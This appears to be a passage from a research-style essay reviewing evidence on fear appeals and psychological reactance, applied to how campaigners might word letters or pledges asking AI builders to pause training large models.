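The findings may differ partly because the two reviews counted different outcomes. Peters and colleagues included only studies that measured behaviour, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart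 made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. But Tannenbaum and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed the three outcomes separately, so the choice of outcome probably isn't the whole explanation.

A larger difference is what "without efficacy" means. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each message included a statement about efficacy. But a reader of a frightening advertisement about car crashes already knows that seat belts work and how to fasten one, so she may have high efficacy even if the advertisement doesn't mention seat belts. Peters and colleagues accepted only studies in which experimenters had varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, so people in the low-efficacy groups are more likely to have doubted the remedy.

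In one experiment from the larger analysis, Smalec and Klingle tested frightening messages that urged people with bulimia to seek help. One version assured them that "It'll be easy, don't worry", while another warned that it would probably be difficult. The reassuring version had a large positive effect on seeking help (d = 1.40), and the discouraging one had a negative effect (d = −0.60). Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the apparent backfire could be due to chance. In a much larger experiment from the same analysis, Wong and Cappella had more than 270 people in each comparison. The low-efficacy version of their message had almost no effect on intentions (d = −0.01), while the high-efficacy version had a large positive effect (d = 0.81).

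Peters and colleagues isolated the effect of efficacy better because they compared groups within the same study, which keeps the topic and audience constant. Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared messages from different experiments, and a message with an efficacy statement may differ from others in many ways. But Peters and colleagues had only six studies, too few to distinguish confidently between no effect and an effect of 0.21.

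For AI builders, the result from Peters and colleagues is probably the better guide. Drivers already trust seat belts, but many builders have heard the argument that a pause is useless because competitors would carry on. If a letter describes a catastrophe without answering that argument, builders will think of it and doubt that a pause would help, so the warning will probably have little effect on what they do.

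### Does fear make people defensive?

The danger control part of Witte's model has more support than the fear control part. Roberto and colleagues tested both during the COVID-19 pandemic, when almost everyone was seeing frightening messages. They surveyed 164 American students in early April 2020 and again about a month later. As the model predicts, students who were more afraid intended more strongly to keep their distance from others, and those with stronger intentions did so more often.

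According to the model, fear also leads to defensive responses when people lack a remedy. But more fearful students were slightly less likely to tune out news about the virus, and fear was not significantly associated with thinking the news was exaggerated. Students who thought distancing was effective and easy were less likely to tune out the news or to think it was exaggerated.

This was a survey, not an experiment, and it is a weak test of the prediction. Most students had a remedy they believed in, rating distancing on average 4.17 out of 5 for effectiveness and 3.99 for ease, so few of them would have been in the situation where the model predicts fear control. Roberto and colleagues also measured fear and defensiveness at the same time. If ignoring the news makes people less afraid, the students who ignored it most should have had the least fear, which is roughly what the survey showed.

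Other tests have had conflicting results. Roberto and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Popova, which found seven studies testing whether fear causes defensive responses. Two supported the prediction, two contradicted it and three had mixed results.

Even adding a remedy doesn't reliably help. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 230 adults in Mexico and Chile to a Red Cross course on the dangers of smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity, or to one of two versions that added practical advice and the information that the resulting diseases are preventable. The additions made no significant difference to how capable people felt, how defensive they were or whether they intended to change. The experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. Most participants had probably already heard many times that exercise is good for them, and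 practical advice may do more for people who don't yet know what would reduce a danger.

### One engineer's reasons for carrying on

Nobody has tested Witte's model on people who build AI, so applying it to them means extrapolating from health research. Suppose an engineer trains large models at an American company on an H-1B visa, which lets her work in the United States only while an employer sponsors her. She reads a letter warning that advanced AI could kill everyone and urging people like her to stop building it.

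She first considers the threat. If she thinks human extinction is about as likely as an alien invasion, the model predicts she will lose interest. Her indifference would be neither fear control nor reactance, and a better plan for stopping would not change it. The writers would have to convince her of the danger first.

If the letter does frighten her, she asks whether stopping would help. Her company could replace her, and if the whole company stopped, its rivals could continue. Health campaigners rarely face this difficulty, because sunscreen protects the person who wears it whatever her neighbours do. Environmental messages are a closer comparison, since one household's choices barely affect the climate. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals on environmental topics had an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental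 and social topics. Both figures come from a small number of comparisons, and the lower one may have other causes, but it is what we would expect if people doubted that their actions mattered.

The engineer also asks herself whether she could stop. If she refused to train models, she might be fired and then have 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor her, possibly with no savings to live on. The finding that self-efficacy information made no difference offers little guidance here, because health messages mostly try to give people confidence or skills. She already knows how to stop working, but encouragement can't give her a way to do it without losing her income and possibly her home.

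Under the model, low efficacy on both counts should lead to fear control. She might stop reading about AI risk, or tell herself that the company's safety team will take care of it. To an observer, this could look like reactance to the letter's demand. But a more polite letter wouldn't help her, because she would still be frightened and have nothing useful to do.

The engineer may also be right that her stopping won't help. If rivals would continue, a campaigner who called her view denial would be wrong. A health campaigner can raise response efficacy by telling people a fact they didn't know, such as how well a vaccine works, but the engineer may know more about her company's rivals than the letter's writers do. To raise her response efficacy, campaigners might have to change what those rivals would do, for example through a law or an agreement, and then show her evidence of the change.

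The letter's request that she give up work she is proud of could make matters worse. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked separately at fear appeals that mentioned death and targeted something people did partly for their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect was slightly negative (d = −0.11), but this could easily be chance, as the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18. This is still the closest result to telling an engineer that work she is proud of could kill people, and it is no evidence that such a message would persuade her.

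Warnings might work better if they asked for less. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they asked people to do something once (d = 0.43) as when they asked for a repeated behaviour (d = 0.21). Stopping work means refusing to work every day for months, whereas signing a public statement, as AI company employees did with "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, takes a few minutes and is much less likely to make anyone lose a visa. How useful signing seems to an engineer depends on whether they think governments will listen.

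### A pledge that binds only if others join

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal published online in 2026, tries to solve the engineer's problem with a conditional pledge. She would promise to leave her work on making AI more capable for at least a set number of months, but only if a set number of employees at every leading AI company made the same promise. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal draws on the example of biologists who agreed to halt research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

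The author presents the pledge as a way to overcome researchers' feeling of powerlessness and does not discuss Witte's model, but in that model's terms the pledge could raise both kinds of efficacy. It should raise response efficacy because the engineer would leave only if people at rival companies left too, so she would no longer have to wonder what leaving alone would achieve. Her name would stay confidential until enough people had signed, so she could commit herself without immediately risking her job. If the pledge took effect, she could choose how to honour it, for example by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or by coming to work and doing only safety research. These options should raise self-efficacy, especially if her employer allowed one of them.

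How much either belief rose would depend on the details. If the threshold were 50 people at each company, organisers might reach it fairly soon, but a company with thousands of staff could probably keep training models without them. If it were half the technical staff, a walkout would disrupt training far more, but the engineer might doubt that it would ever happen. The proposal doesn't specify the number of people or the number of months.

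A published count of signatures could help or hurt. The website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies. If the count rose, the engineer would see that others were willing to act. If it stayed at a dozen for months, she would have stronger evidence that they weren't. The author suggests that even a failed pledge could be useful by undermining the argument that governments can leave the industry to regulate itself. That might help campaigners, but it would give the engineer no reason to think her own signature mattered.

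For someone on a visa, the pledge postpones the risk without removing it. Once the pledge reaches its threshold, the names become public, and an employer could still fire those who leave. Firing several hundred engineers would hurt the company more than firing one, so signatories would have some protection if enough people joined. The organisers would also need to check that people really work at the companies without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no way to do this without risk. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well. If they did not join, the engineer would again have to wonder whether rivals would carry on.

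A reader of the proposal raised a more basic doubt about response efficacy. If progress depends mainly on computing power and data, losing researchers may not slow it much. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. As AI systems take over more of the research, an engineer has more reason to think her company could manage without her.

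The pledge is only a proposal, and its author was asking for feedback and could not lead the project. Even if someone launched it and many builders signed, that wouldn't show that efficacy was the reason, because a voluntary pledge that binds people only on terms they have accepted also threatens their freedom less than a demand to stop. Builders who had ignored an open letter might sign because they finally saw a point in stopping, or because nobody was ordering them to.

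## Which ways of wording a request reduce resistance?

Campaigners can avoid ordering anyone to stop by using a conditional pledge or by taking the orders out of an ordinary open letter. Psychologists have tested several ways to make a request less irritating, such as telling people that the choice is theirs, warning them that they may feel pressured, telling a story, joking and being polite. The first has been the most popular, and it seems to help mainly when the rest of the message is forceful. Almost all the experiments concern small favours or everyday habits, so campaigners can use them to choose techniques to try on AI builders, but not to predict how well those techniques would work on people whose careers are at stake.

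### Telling people that the choice is theirs

A restoration postscript is a short statement at the end of a message telling readers that the decision is theirs. Miller and colleagues tested one in 2007 on college students who read messages encouraging exercise. Some messages ended with a passage that included "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Others ended with a neutral passage asking students to move on to the next step. Students who read that the choice was theirs saw the message as less of a threat to their freedom. Miller and colleagues thought that postscripts could prevent boomerang effects, but *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* (Bessarabova, 2010) points out that they did not examine whether the postscript changed attitudes.

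Bessarabova did examine this, using messages about recycling. Participants read a forceful or a mild message with one of the two kinds of ending, then estimated how far apart various ideas seemed. A short distance between "recycling" and "me" indicated a strong intention to recycle, and one between "recycling" and "good" indicated a favourable attitude.

| Message | Ending | Distance from "recycling" to "me" | Distance from "recycling" to "good" |
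|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful | Neutral | 168 | 108 |
| Forceful | Choice is yours | 137 | 70 |
| Mild | Neutral | 123 | 81 |
| Mild | Choice is yours | 132 | 107 |

The postscript made the forceful message more persuasive but the mild one less persuasive. Bessarabova proposes that people who have just read a command are relieved to learn that they can still decide, whereas readers of a mild message may not notice the attempt to influence them until the postscript draws attention to it.

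The postscript's harm to mild messages is less certain than its benefit to forceful ones. The distances are imprecise, since among people who read no message, the distance from "recycling" to "good" was 90 in one of Bessarabova's analyses and 119 in another. That gap is larger than the 26 units by which the postscript seemed to worsen attitudes after a mild message. In a later recycling experiment, which Reynolds-Tylus reviews, the postscript again helped after a forceful message, but it made no difference after a mild one. *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, a journal article on what appears to be part of Bessarabova's experiment, also concludes only that the postscript was ineffective with mild messages.

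If a letter already asks AI builders to "consider" stopping, adding "the choice is yours" will probably not help and could do slight harm. Campaigners who use "must" have more to gain from this postscript, but they could also just delete the "must". Bessarabova's results don't clearly favour either option, since the forceful message with a postscript produced better attitudes, while the mild message without one produced stronger intentions.

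Postscripts don't always work, even after forceful messages. In 2015, Quick and colleagues found no benefit from adding one to radio advertisements for organ donation, perhaps because theirs had fewer than ten words and earlier ones had more than fifty. Bernard tested 396 people in *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process* and found that statements about choice reduced negative thoughts but not anger, and only for messages about exercise, not nutrition. But in a published experiment with 394 people, statements placed before the message reduced reactance about as much as statements placed after it, and the benefit was still there a week later.

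Campaigners can honestly add a postscript saying that the choice is the reader's only if the reader really has one. An engineer is free to ignore an open letter, so a postscript telling her so is honest. Supporters of a law against training large models can't honestly tell her that the choice is hers. If she knows that the campaigners behind the letter are also lobbying for such a law, the postscript may strike her as dishonest.

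### "But you are free"

The "but you are free" technique is the spoken version of a postscript. Someone asking a stranger for bus fare, for example, adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies with more than 22,000 people, and the added words doubled the chance that people would agree.

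A later meta-analysis casts serious doubt on that result. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Using the same conversion as for forceful wording, about 61 people in 100 would agree to a request with the added words, and 39 to one without them. But Fillon and colleagues judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the average effect was 0.11, or about 53 people against 47. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.40, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the overall average. They also estimated that about 6% of all tests of the technique, including unpublished ones, would produce a statistically significant result, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone.

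Even if the technique works, it may not help a campaign for a pause. It worked better face to face than in other settings, and the favours were small. A stranger who feels free to refuse may still hand over some change because it is so little money, but an engineer asked to give up her work would be sacrificing much more and may use that freedom to refuse.

### Offering a choice of actions

Letting people decide how to comply also restores some freedom. Bessarabova describes a 1975 experiment by Heilman and Garner in which participants were asked to taste vinegar. Some would earn a bonus for each tasting, while others would face a penalty if they refused. Compliance was lowest among people who faced the penalty and could not choose which of four vinegars to taste. People who faced the penalty but could choose the vinegar complied as often as those who had both the choice and the bonus.

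More recent experiments have measured reactance directly. In a 2015 experiment by Shen, students who read that they could protect themselves from skin cancer with sunscreen or with clothing felt less threatened than students who read only about sunscreen. The difference was larger when the wording was forceful. In 2019, Reynolds-Tylus and others gave people a list of five ways to save energy or water. People felt less reactance when they could choose the ones that suited them than when they had to do all five.

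Choosing from a list of five is also less work than doing everything on it, so the smaller burden may explain part of that result. The vinegar experiment avoids this problem because people had to taste vinegar either way. Campaigners could copy it by letting a laboratory choose between postponing its next training run and keeping that run to the scale of its current models. Either choice would prevent a larger model, so offering it would not weaken the campaigners' demand.

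### Warning people that they may feel pressured

Campaigners can leave a message as it is but first warn people that it may annoy them. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011), from the University of Maryland, proposed this as a way to prevent reactance. Psychologists call such a warning an inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine, because people who expect to feel pressured may be better prepared to resist the feeling. A letter to AI builders might open with "You may feel that we are telling you how to do your job."

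In 2015, Richards and Banas tested whether warning people before they read a message about drinking would reduce reactance. People who had read a warning felt less threatened and less reactance than people who had not. In a follow-up experiment with 181 people, an elaborate warning that emphasised how threatening they might find a message about drinking increased their reactance. In another, with 159 people, a brief warning reduced reactance to a message about soft drinks, but only if the message was mild.

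A warning could fail by leading people to expect an attempt at persuasion. Bessarabova cites Benoit's 1998 meta-analysis of 12 studies, in which people who knew a persuasive message was coming were less persuaded by it. An engineer who reads "You may feel annoyed" could easily take it to mean "we are about to try to change your mind," even though the two statements have different purposes.

As Richards and colleagues note, warnings seem to work mainly with mild messages, and postscripts mainly with forceful ones. Campaigners sending a mild letter would therefore do better to try a brief warning than a postscript, though most of the evidence for warnings comes from one small experiment about soft drinks.

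### Stories

Stories may reduce reactance by making people less aware that someone wants to persuade them. In a 2010 experiment by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, which Reynolds-Tylus describes, students watched either a drama or a factual programme about unplanned teenage pregnancy. Those who watched the drama were less inclined to see it as meant to persuade them. The more students saw a programme as meant to persuade them, the more reactance they felt, and those who felt more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

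Gardner and Leshner found in 2016 that stories also reduced resistance in print. People who read advice on living with diabetes as a story felt less angry, thought of fewer counterarguments and had a better opinion of the advice than people who read it as plain information. Readers also felt less reactance when the text described how their choices affected family and friends rather than the readers themselves. Calls to stop AI development already mostly describe harm to other people, so shifting the focus to others would make little difference.

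An open letter's purpose is hard to hide because its writers state their demand and sign their names. A novel or film about an AI disaster might conceal its purpose better. But if it contained no request, the audience would have to work out for themselves that laboratories should stop, and AI builders might draw a different lesson, such as the need for better safety research.

### Jokes

The vaccine experiment by Richards and colleagues included a joke that anyone who had survived arcade ball pits as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. The joke did not make the command feel less threatening, and on balance it increased reactance. People who found the post funnier felt less reactance, which accounted for a reduction of 0.17 units, but the joke also raised reactance by 0.33 units for reasons unrelated to how funny people found it. Richards and colleagues suspect that a joke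 from a public health agency during a pandemic seemed flippant and disrespectful to people with doubts.

The experiment does not show that the joke lowered people's opinion of the vaccines overall. Apart from its effect through reactance, the joke was associated with vaccine ratings about half a point higher, although this could be due to chance (p = .09). The experiment also tested only one joke, and another might have worked better.

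Other studies give little reason to expect humour to reduce reactance much. Pechmann (2025), in *Can Humor Decrease Reactance to Behavioral Interventions?*, showed 104 people either a funny or a serious campaign for bicycle helmets and found no significant difference in perceived threat to freedom or reactance, though such a small sample could have missed a modest effect. Pechmann also describes an experiment by Skurka and others in which humorous campaigns provoked less reactance than informative or frightening ones, but only when participants could choose which kind to watch, so the choice may have mattered more than the humour. The risk of seeming flippant would be even greater in a letter warning of human extinction than it was in a post about vaccines.

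### Politeness

In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), Cox, Wester and van Berkel asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eating a large pizza or watering the garden with a hose. A chatbot then tried to talk them out of it. One version was direct ("You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese"), and another was polite ("I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal"). A third was worded as if its disapproval had slipped out, with hesitations and corrections.

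The polite chatbot made people less angry, threatened their freedom less and was generally the most persuasive. People also found it boring. The hesitant chatbot was more surprising and amusing, but it provoked some reactance. Its persuasiveness fell between that of the other two.

Politeness may not explain the whole difference between the chatbots. Both suggested an alternative, but the direct one also told people what they should not do, and the polite one sometimes acknowledged their right to choose. Either difference could have affected reactance, regardless of tone. In an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual that Cox and colleagues cite, people found a direct request followed by "but you are free" less threatening than a polite request and complied with it more often. That result also needs caution because research on "but you are free" has held up poorly.

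AI builders who receive many appeals could find a polite letter easy to put aside. Pechmann notes that gentle wording can also suggest that nobody expects people to comply. If campaigners believe the next training run could kill people, a letter that begins "Have you perhaps considered" may make builders think the campaigners aren't very worried.

### Creating doubt instead of applying pressure

Adam-Troian and Bélanger (2024), in *The Uncertainty-Dissuasion Model of Reactance Inhibition*, take a different approach. They argue that the best way to avoid reactance is to stop trying to persuade people and instead to dissuade them from acting on attitudes they already hold, by making them less certain. The model describes three ways to do this. For an engineer who is about to train a larger model, they might look like this:

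- Before she reads any appeal, someone raises doubt about her existing attitude. A colleague might ask how she would know if the new model were unsafe.
- While she reads, the writers make her less confident in her own reactions. People rely more on a thought when they feel sure of it, so an objection that she isn't sure about should count for less.
- The writers also weaken the judgements that make her angry. She may be less angry if she isn't sure that they are accusing her of anything.

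The model is a theoretical proposal that combines techniques for each stage, and it is not evidence that they would work on AI builders. The colleague's question might have a good answer. An engineer who has spent months on safety tests could explain what they measure and end up more confident. If the question has no good answer, it is an ordinary argument for caution, and campaigners could make it openly. Trying to shake her confidence without giving reasons would be manipulative, and if she noticed, she would have a new reason to resent the campaigners.

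### Four changes that people call "solution-focused"

When people advise campaigners to focus on solutions, they may mean milder wording, positive framing, information about efficacy, or a smaller request. A rewritten letter often combines several of these changes, but the evidence that they reduce reactance is much stronger for some than for others.

Milder wording has the best evidence, which comes from the meta-analyses of forceful language. Bessarabova describes a 1992 experiment in which women chose between two men as possible dates. With no advice, 56% chose the man labelled A. When the experimenter casually mentioned that she liked him, 86% did. When she said she saw no choice but to pick him, only 14% did. The women could resist only by choosing the other man, so the experiment made it unusually easy for pressure to backfire.

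Reducing anger doesn't always change behaviour. Shorey-Fennell and Magnan (2019), in *Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages*, tested 244 young adults who had never attended college. Forceful messages made them angrier and produced more negative thoughts, but did not change how much they drank over the next week. Bernard found more positive attitudes after forceful messages than after mild ones, although the forceful messages provoked more reactance.

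Describing gains instead of losses (positive framing) does not significantly change reactance on average, but it may matter more when the wording is forceful. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* reports an experiment in which 1,350 people in Scotland and England read a newspaper-style article about a new system that would treat adults as organ donors unless they opted out. The forceful version said that people who did not want to donate "must now opt-out". Readers' intentions to donate fell when this version also reported how many people had died waiting for a transplant, but rose when it instead reported how many had received one.

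However, the two articles differed in what they implied about the system's efficacy as well as in framing. The positive one described a "promising increase" in transplants after Wales adopted the system, and the negative one described only a "small increase", so readers of the positive article had more reason to think that the system worked.

Efficacy information makes frightening warnings more persuasive, but the meta-analyses that found this did not isolate its effect on reactance. An engineer might become convinced that a pause would work and still resent the people demanding it.

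A smaller request should in theory cause less reactance, because it threatens less freedom. The best-known research on reducing a request is about the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis, found that this slightly increased how often people said yes (r = .126) but had no significant effect on what they then did (r = .052). These studies don't test whether smaller requests cause less reactance, because they measured only compliance and were designed to test the effect of the earlier refusal, not the size of the request.

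### Rewriting a demand to stop

The table starts with a commanding call to stop training large models and changes it one step at a time. Each version keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | Text | Expected effect | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "You must stop training models larger than today's largest. You have no alternative. If you carry on, people could lose control of AI." | The most reactance | |
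| Milder wording | "We ask you to stop training models larger than today's largest. If you carry on, people could lose control of AI." | Less anger and less freedom threat | Yes |
| Positive framing | "We ask you to stop training models larger than today's largest. If you stop, people are more likely to keep control of AI." | Little or none | Yes |
| Efficacy information | The same, plus "Your main competitors have agreed to stop on the same day, and inspectors will check that they do." | More belief that stopping would help, with an unknown effect on reactance | Yes, but the circumstances are different |
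| Smaller request | The same, but with "stop for six months" in place of "stop" | Probably less freedom threat, though untested | No |

The milder version leaves out "You have no alternative", which campaigners may believe. They could instead write "We know of no other way to prevent this", which expresses how strongly they feel without denying that builders can decide for themselves.

They can add the sentence about competitors only if it is true. If no agreement exists, they could honestly write "We ask you to stop if your main competitors do", but this changes the request, because a laboratory could accept it and keep training until the others agreed. Mentioning an agreement could also increase reactance in some builders, who might see it as added pressure.

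Asking for six months may reduce freedom threat less than its length suggests if builders expect an extension.

Ending with "The decision is yours" would contradict the original version's claim that builders have no alternative, and the recycling experiments suggest that it would add nothing to the milder versions.

If builders objected less to the last version than to the original, campaigners might credit the better tone when the reason was the shorter stop. Builders might have objected just as strongly to a courteous request for a permanent stop, and accepted a rude request for a six-month one.

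## Would AI builders react more strongly than the people in these experiments?

Asking an AI builder to stop training models is a much larger request than asking a student to recycle. Reactance theory predicts a stronger reaction from builders, because they have more to lose and are used to choosing their own work. Their reactance should also depend on whether they think anyone has the right to restrict them and whether they expect it to happen. Nobody has directly compared builders with other people. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on proposed laws and from scientists in other fields who came under pressure to stop their work.

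### How much builders have to lose

Brehm expected people to react most strongly when they lose a freedom that nothing else can replace. In an example from *Don't Tread on Me*, taking away a food people want should provoke more reactance if they have nothing else to eat. Someone who gives up red meat can eat chicken instead. An engineer who wants to know what a larger model can do has to train one, and only a few companies have enough hardware. A colleague who mainly wants well-paid programming work could find it elsewhere, so a call to pause should bother him less. Psychologists have hardly tested this part of the theory.

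A related prediction is that reactance grows with the proportion of a person's freedoms under threat. An experiment in 1970 supported this, but one in 1975 did not. If the prediction is right, a pause on the largest models should anger an engineer who only trains those models more than an executive whose company could keep selling its existing products.

The importance of a freedom is easy to confuse with the importance of an issue. For example, *You Must Eat Less Meat!* (2026) examines how issue importance affects reactance to messages about eating less meat. Caring about the climate is a reason to accept such a message and loving steak is a reason to resent it, but a person can feel strongly about either one without the other.

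Many AI builders may care about both the danger of AI and their freedom to develop it. An engineer might have joined a laboratory because she thinks advanced AI is dangerous and wants careful people to build it. Her worry should make her more willing to listen to a call for a pause, though her attachment to the work should have the opposite effect. Her reactance would be hard to predict from a survey that asked only how important AI safety was to her.

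### Used to deciding for themselves

People can lose a freedom only if they believed they had it. The Nobel-winning biologist David Baltimore described how firmly his colleagues held such a belief. He wrote in *Limiting science* (1978) that molecular biology had developed in "an era of almost complete permissiveness", in which researchers set their own priorities and met almost no restraints. AI builders who began their careers before 2023 had a similar experience, since hardly anyone needed official permission to train a model.

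An engineer who joined a laboratory in 2026, after three years of argument about pauses, may never have assumed she would be free to work without restrictions. If so, she should react less to losing that freedom than a colleague who has had it for fifteen years. Calls for a pause could therefore provoke less reactance as they become familiar, unless builders see each new call as part of a growing series of restrictions.

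State of mind may also matter. *Don't Tread on Me* describes a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel in which people who felt safe and certain showed the most reactance to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. An engineer who is confident that her work is going well might therefore react more strongly to a demand to stop than one who has doubts about where the work is leading.

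Builders could react even to a pause that would not affect them. In experiments, people showed reactance when they saw someone else lose a freedom, although their bodies responded more slowly than when they lost one themselves. A developer at a small company whose models are far below any proposed limit might resent a pause on behalf of friends at a larger company.

### Does a legitimate demand provoke less reactance?

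In the British experiments, people seemed to resent "should not" largely because they thought the doctor had less right to say it. But a good reason for a restriction doesn't always make people less angry. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, also asked the 57 students in the heart-rate experiment how they felt about being refused a flat. Some were given no reason, and others were told that the landlord had had bad experiences with student tenants. A control group imagined getting the flat.

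On a five-point scale, reactance averaged 3.84 among students who heard no explanation and 3.78 among those who heard one, compared with 2.19 in the control group. Anger averaged 3.35, 3.19 and 2.00 in the same three groups. The explanation made no significant difference to how restricted or angry the students said they felt.

The experiment had about 19 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Some of the anger may also have been disappointment, because only the control group got the flat. A student may also not accept that other tenants' behaviour justifies turning her away. An AI builder whose own laboratory has never had a serious accident could feel the same about a pause.

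Interviews with scientists give a better idea of which limits they consider legitimate. In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner spoke to 41 researchers at leading American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. The researchers included ten sociologists, nine microbiologists and one computer scientist. When Kempner and her colleagues published their first findings in 2005, CBS News reported that half the researchers felt constrained by formal limits, such as funding bans, and even more by unspoken rules about what to study. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) gives a fuller account, including the researchers' views on four statements.

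| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications | 28 | 5 |
| Society has the right to limit what scientists study and how they do it | 23 | 15 |
| A journal editor should reject a paper if the researchers collected the data unethically | 36 | 4 |
| A journal editor should reject a paper if its results would undermine or clash with social norms | 2 | 37 |

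More than half accepted that society may limit research, and nearly all supported rules about how to gather data. Almost none wanted editors to suppress a result because it was unwelcome. If AI builders think the same way, they should find "do not train a model this large without these safety tests" more legitimate than "do not find out what a model this large can do".

The researchers accepted actual policies much less readily than limits in general. They dismissed restrictions they blamed on electoral politics, and many named the limits on stem-cell research as excessive. Many wanted scientists to decide which research is too dangerous, and one said that "legislators aren't necessarily the wisest people" to judge it. An AI builder could likewise tell a pollster that society has a right to regulate AI and then object to every bill a legislature considers.

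These were academics, and only 43% of those Kempner approached took part. People who build commercial products may have different ideas about what society can ask of them, so surveys of AI researchers' views are a more direct guide.

### Restrictions that might not happen

People sometimes fight a new restriction and sometimes persuade themselves that it is a good idea. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. They tested the role of certainty in two experiments.

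In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read instead that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, and that they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

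Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (β = 0.26, where β is a standardised effect size and 0 means no effect). Those who thought it still needed a vote viewed them less favourably (β = −0.18), although this difference was only borderline significant. Both effects were larger among students who drove often (0.41 and −0.40) and absent among those who rarely drove. This is some of the best evidence that people react more when they would lose something they use. Most AI builders would be in that position if AI development were paused or stopped.

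The students might have inferred that a law still needing a vote may have opponents with good arguments. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans to read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most also read about a planned ban in either the United States or India. Both versions included the same hints about whether the ban was sensible, but only the American ban would restrict the participants.

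People said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them if they read that an American ban on it was certain than if they read about an equally certain ban in India. They said it mattered more if they read that officials might still vote the American ban down. A "quite small" chance of defeat had about the same effect as a "reasonable" one.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explained the pattern by saying that fighting something you can't change is pointless. If you might win, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates you to try.

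### Would builders resist a call more than a law?

These results suggest that AI builders might resist a proposed pause more than one that was certain to happen. An open letter wouldn't necessarily provoke the most resistance, though, because the uncertain bans in the experiments were still likely to pass, and builders may see no need to fight a letter that no government supports. If Laurin's explanation is right, resistance should be strongest when a bill has a serious chance of passing and builders think they can stop it.

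Even an enacted pause on AI would rarely be absolute. Laurin and colleagues say a driving ban for older people would not be absolute if some of them could keep driving, if it was hard to enforce, or if opponents might get it repealed. An AI pause could easily have all three weaknesses. A limit on computing power would still allow smaller models, inspectors may struggle to find hidden training runs, and companies can lobby for repeal. A six-month pause is also temporary by design. Nobody knows how much each of these would matter, because the experiments varied only how certain the ban was.

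The participants also read only a few paragraphs about a law, and none of them had to drive more slowly or put a phone away. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalise every restriction that is certain to take effect. They give the hypothetical example of a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. An engineer who sees her work as a vocation might feel much the same about a permanent ban on it.

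Evidence from real policies is mixed. Three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. People rationalised each more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. But most people can give up bottled water easily. The American students who drank more after the drinking age rose had lost something that mattered more to them, and they could still get alcohol.

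How people learn about a restriction may also affect whether they accept it. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when their attention wasn't drawn to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to think about it. An AI builder is unlikely to overlook that a pause restricts her, and she may spend weeks thinking about it. The wording of a rule can also cause anger. The British government introduced its COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020 with the words "You must stay at home!", and Krpan and Dolan, in *You Must Stay at Home!*, found in three studies that such commands made people feel threatened and angry.

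Campaigners can't avoid the uncertain stage by going straight to legislation. A law has to be a proposal first, and that is when builders have the most reason to resist and the best chance of changing the outcome.

### What scientists did when politicians attacked their work

Reactance need not lead to open defiance. In July 2003, US congressman Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to cancel five National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. It failed by two votes. A few months later, congressional staff sent the NIH a conservative lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The NIH defended all of the grants, and nobody lost funding.

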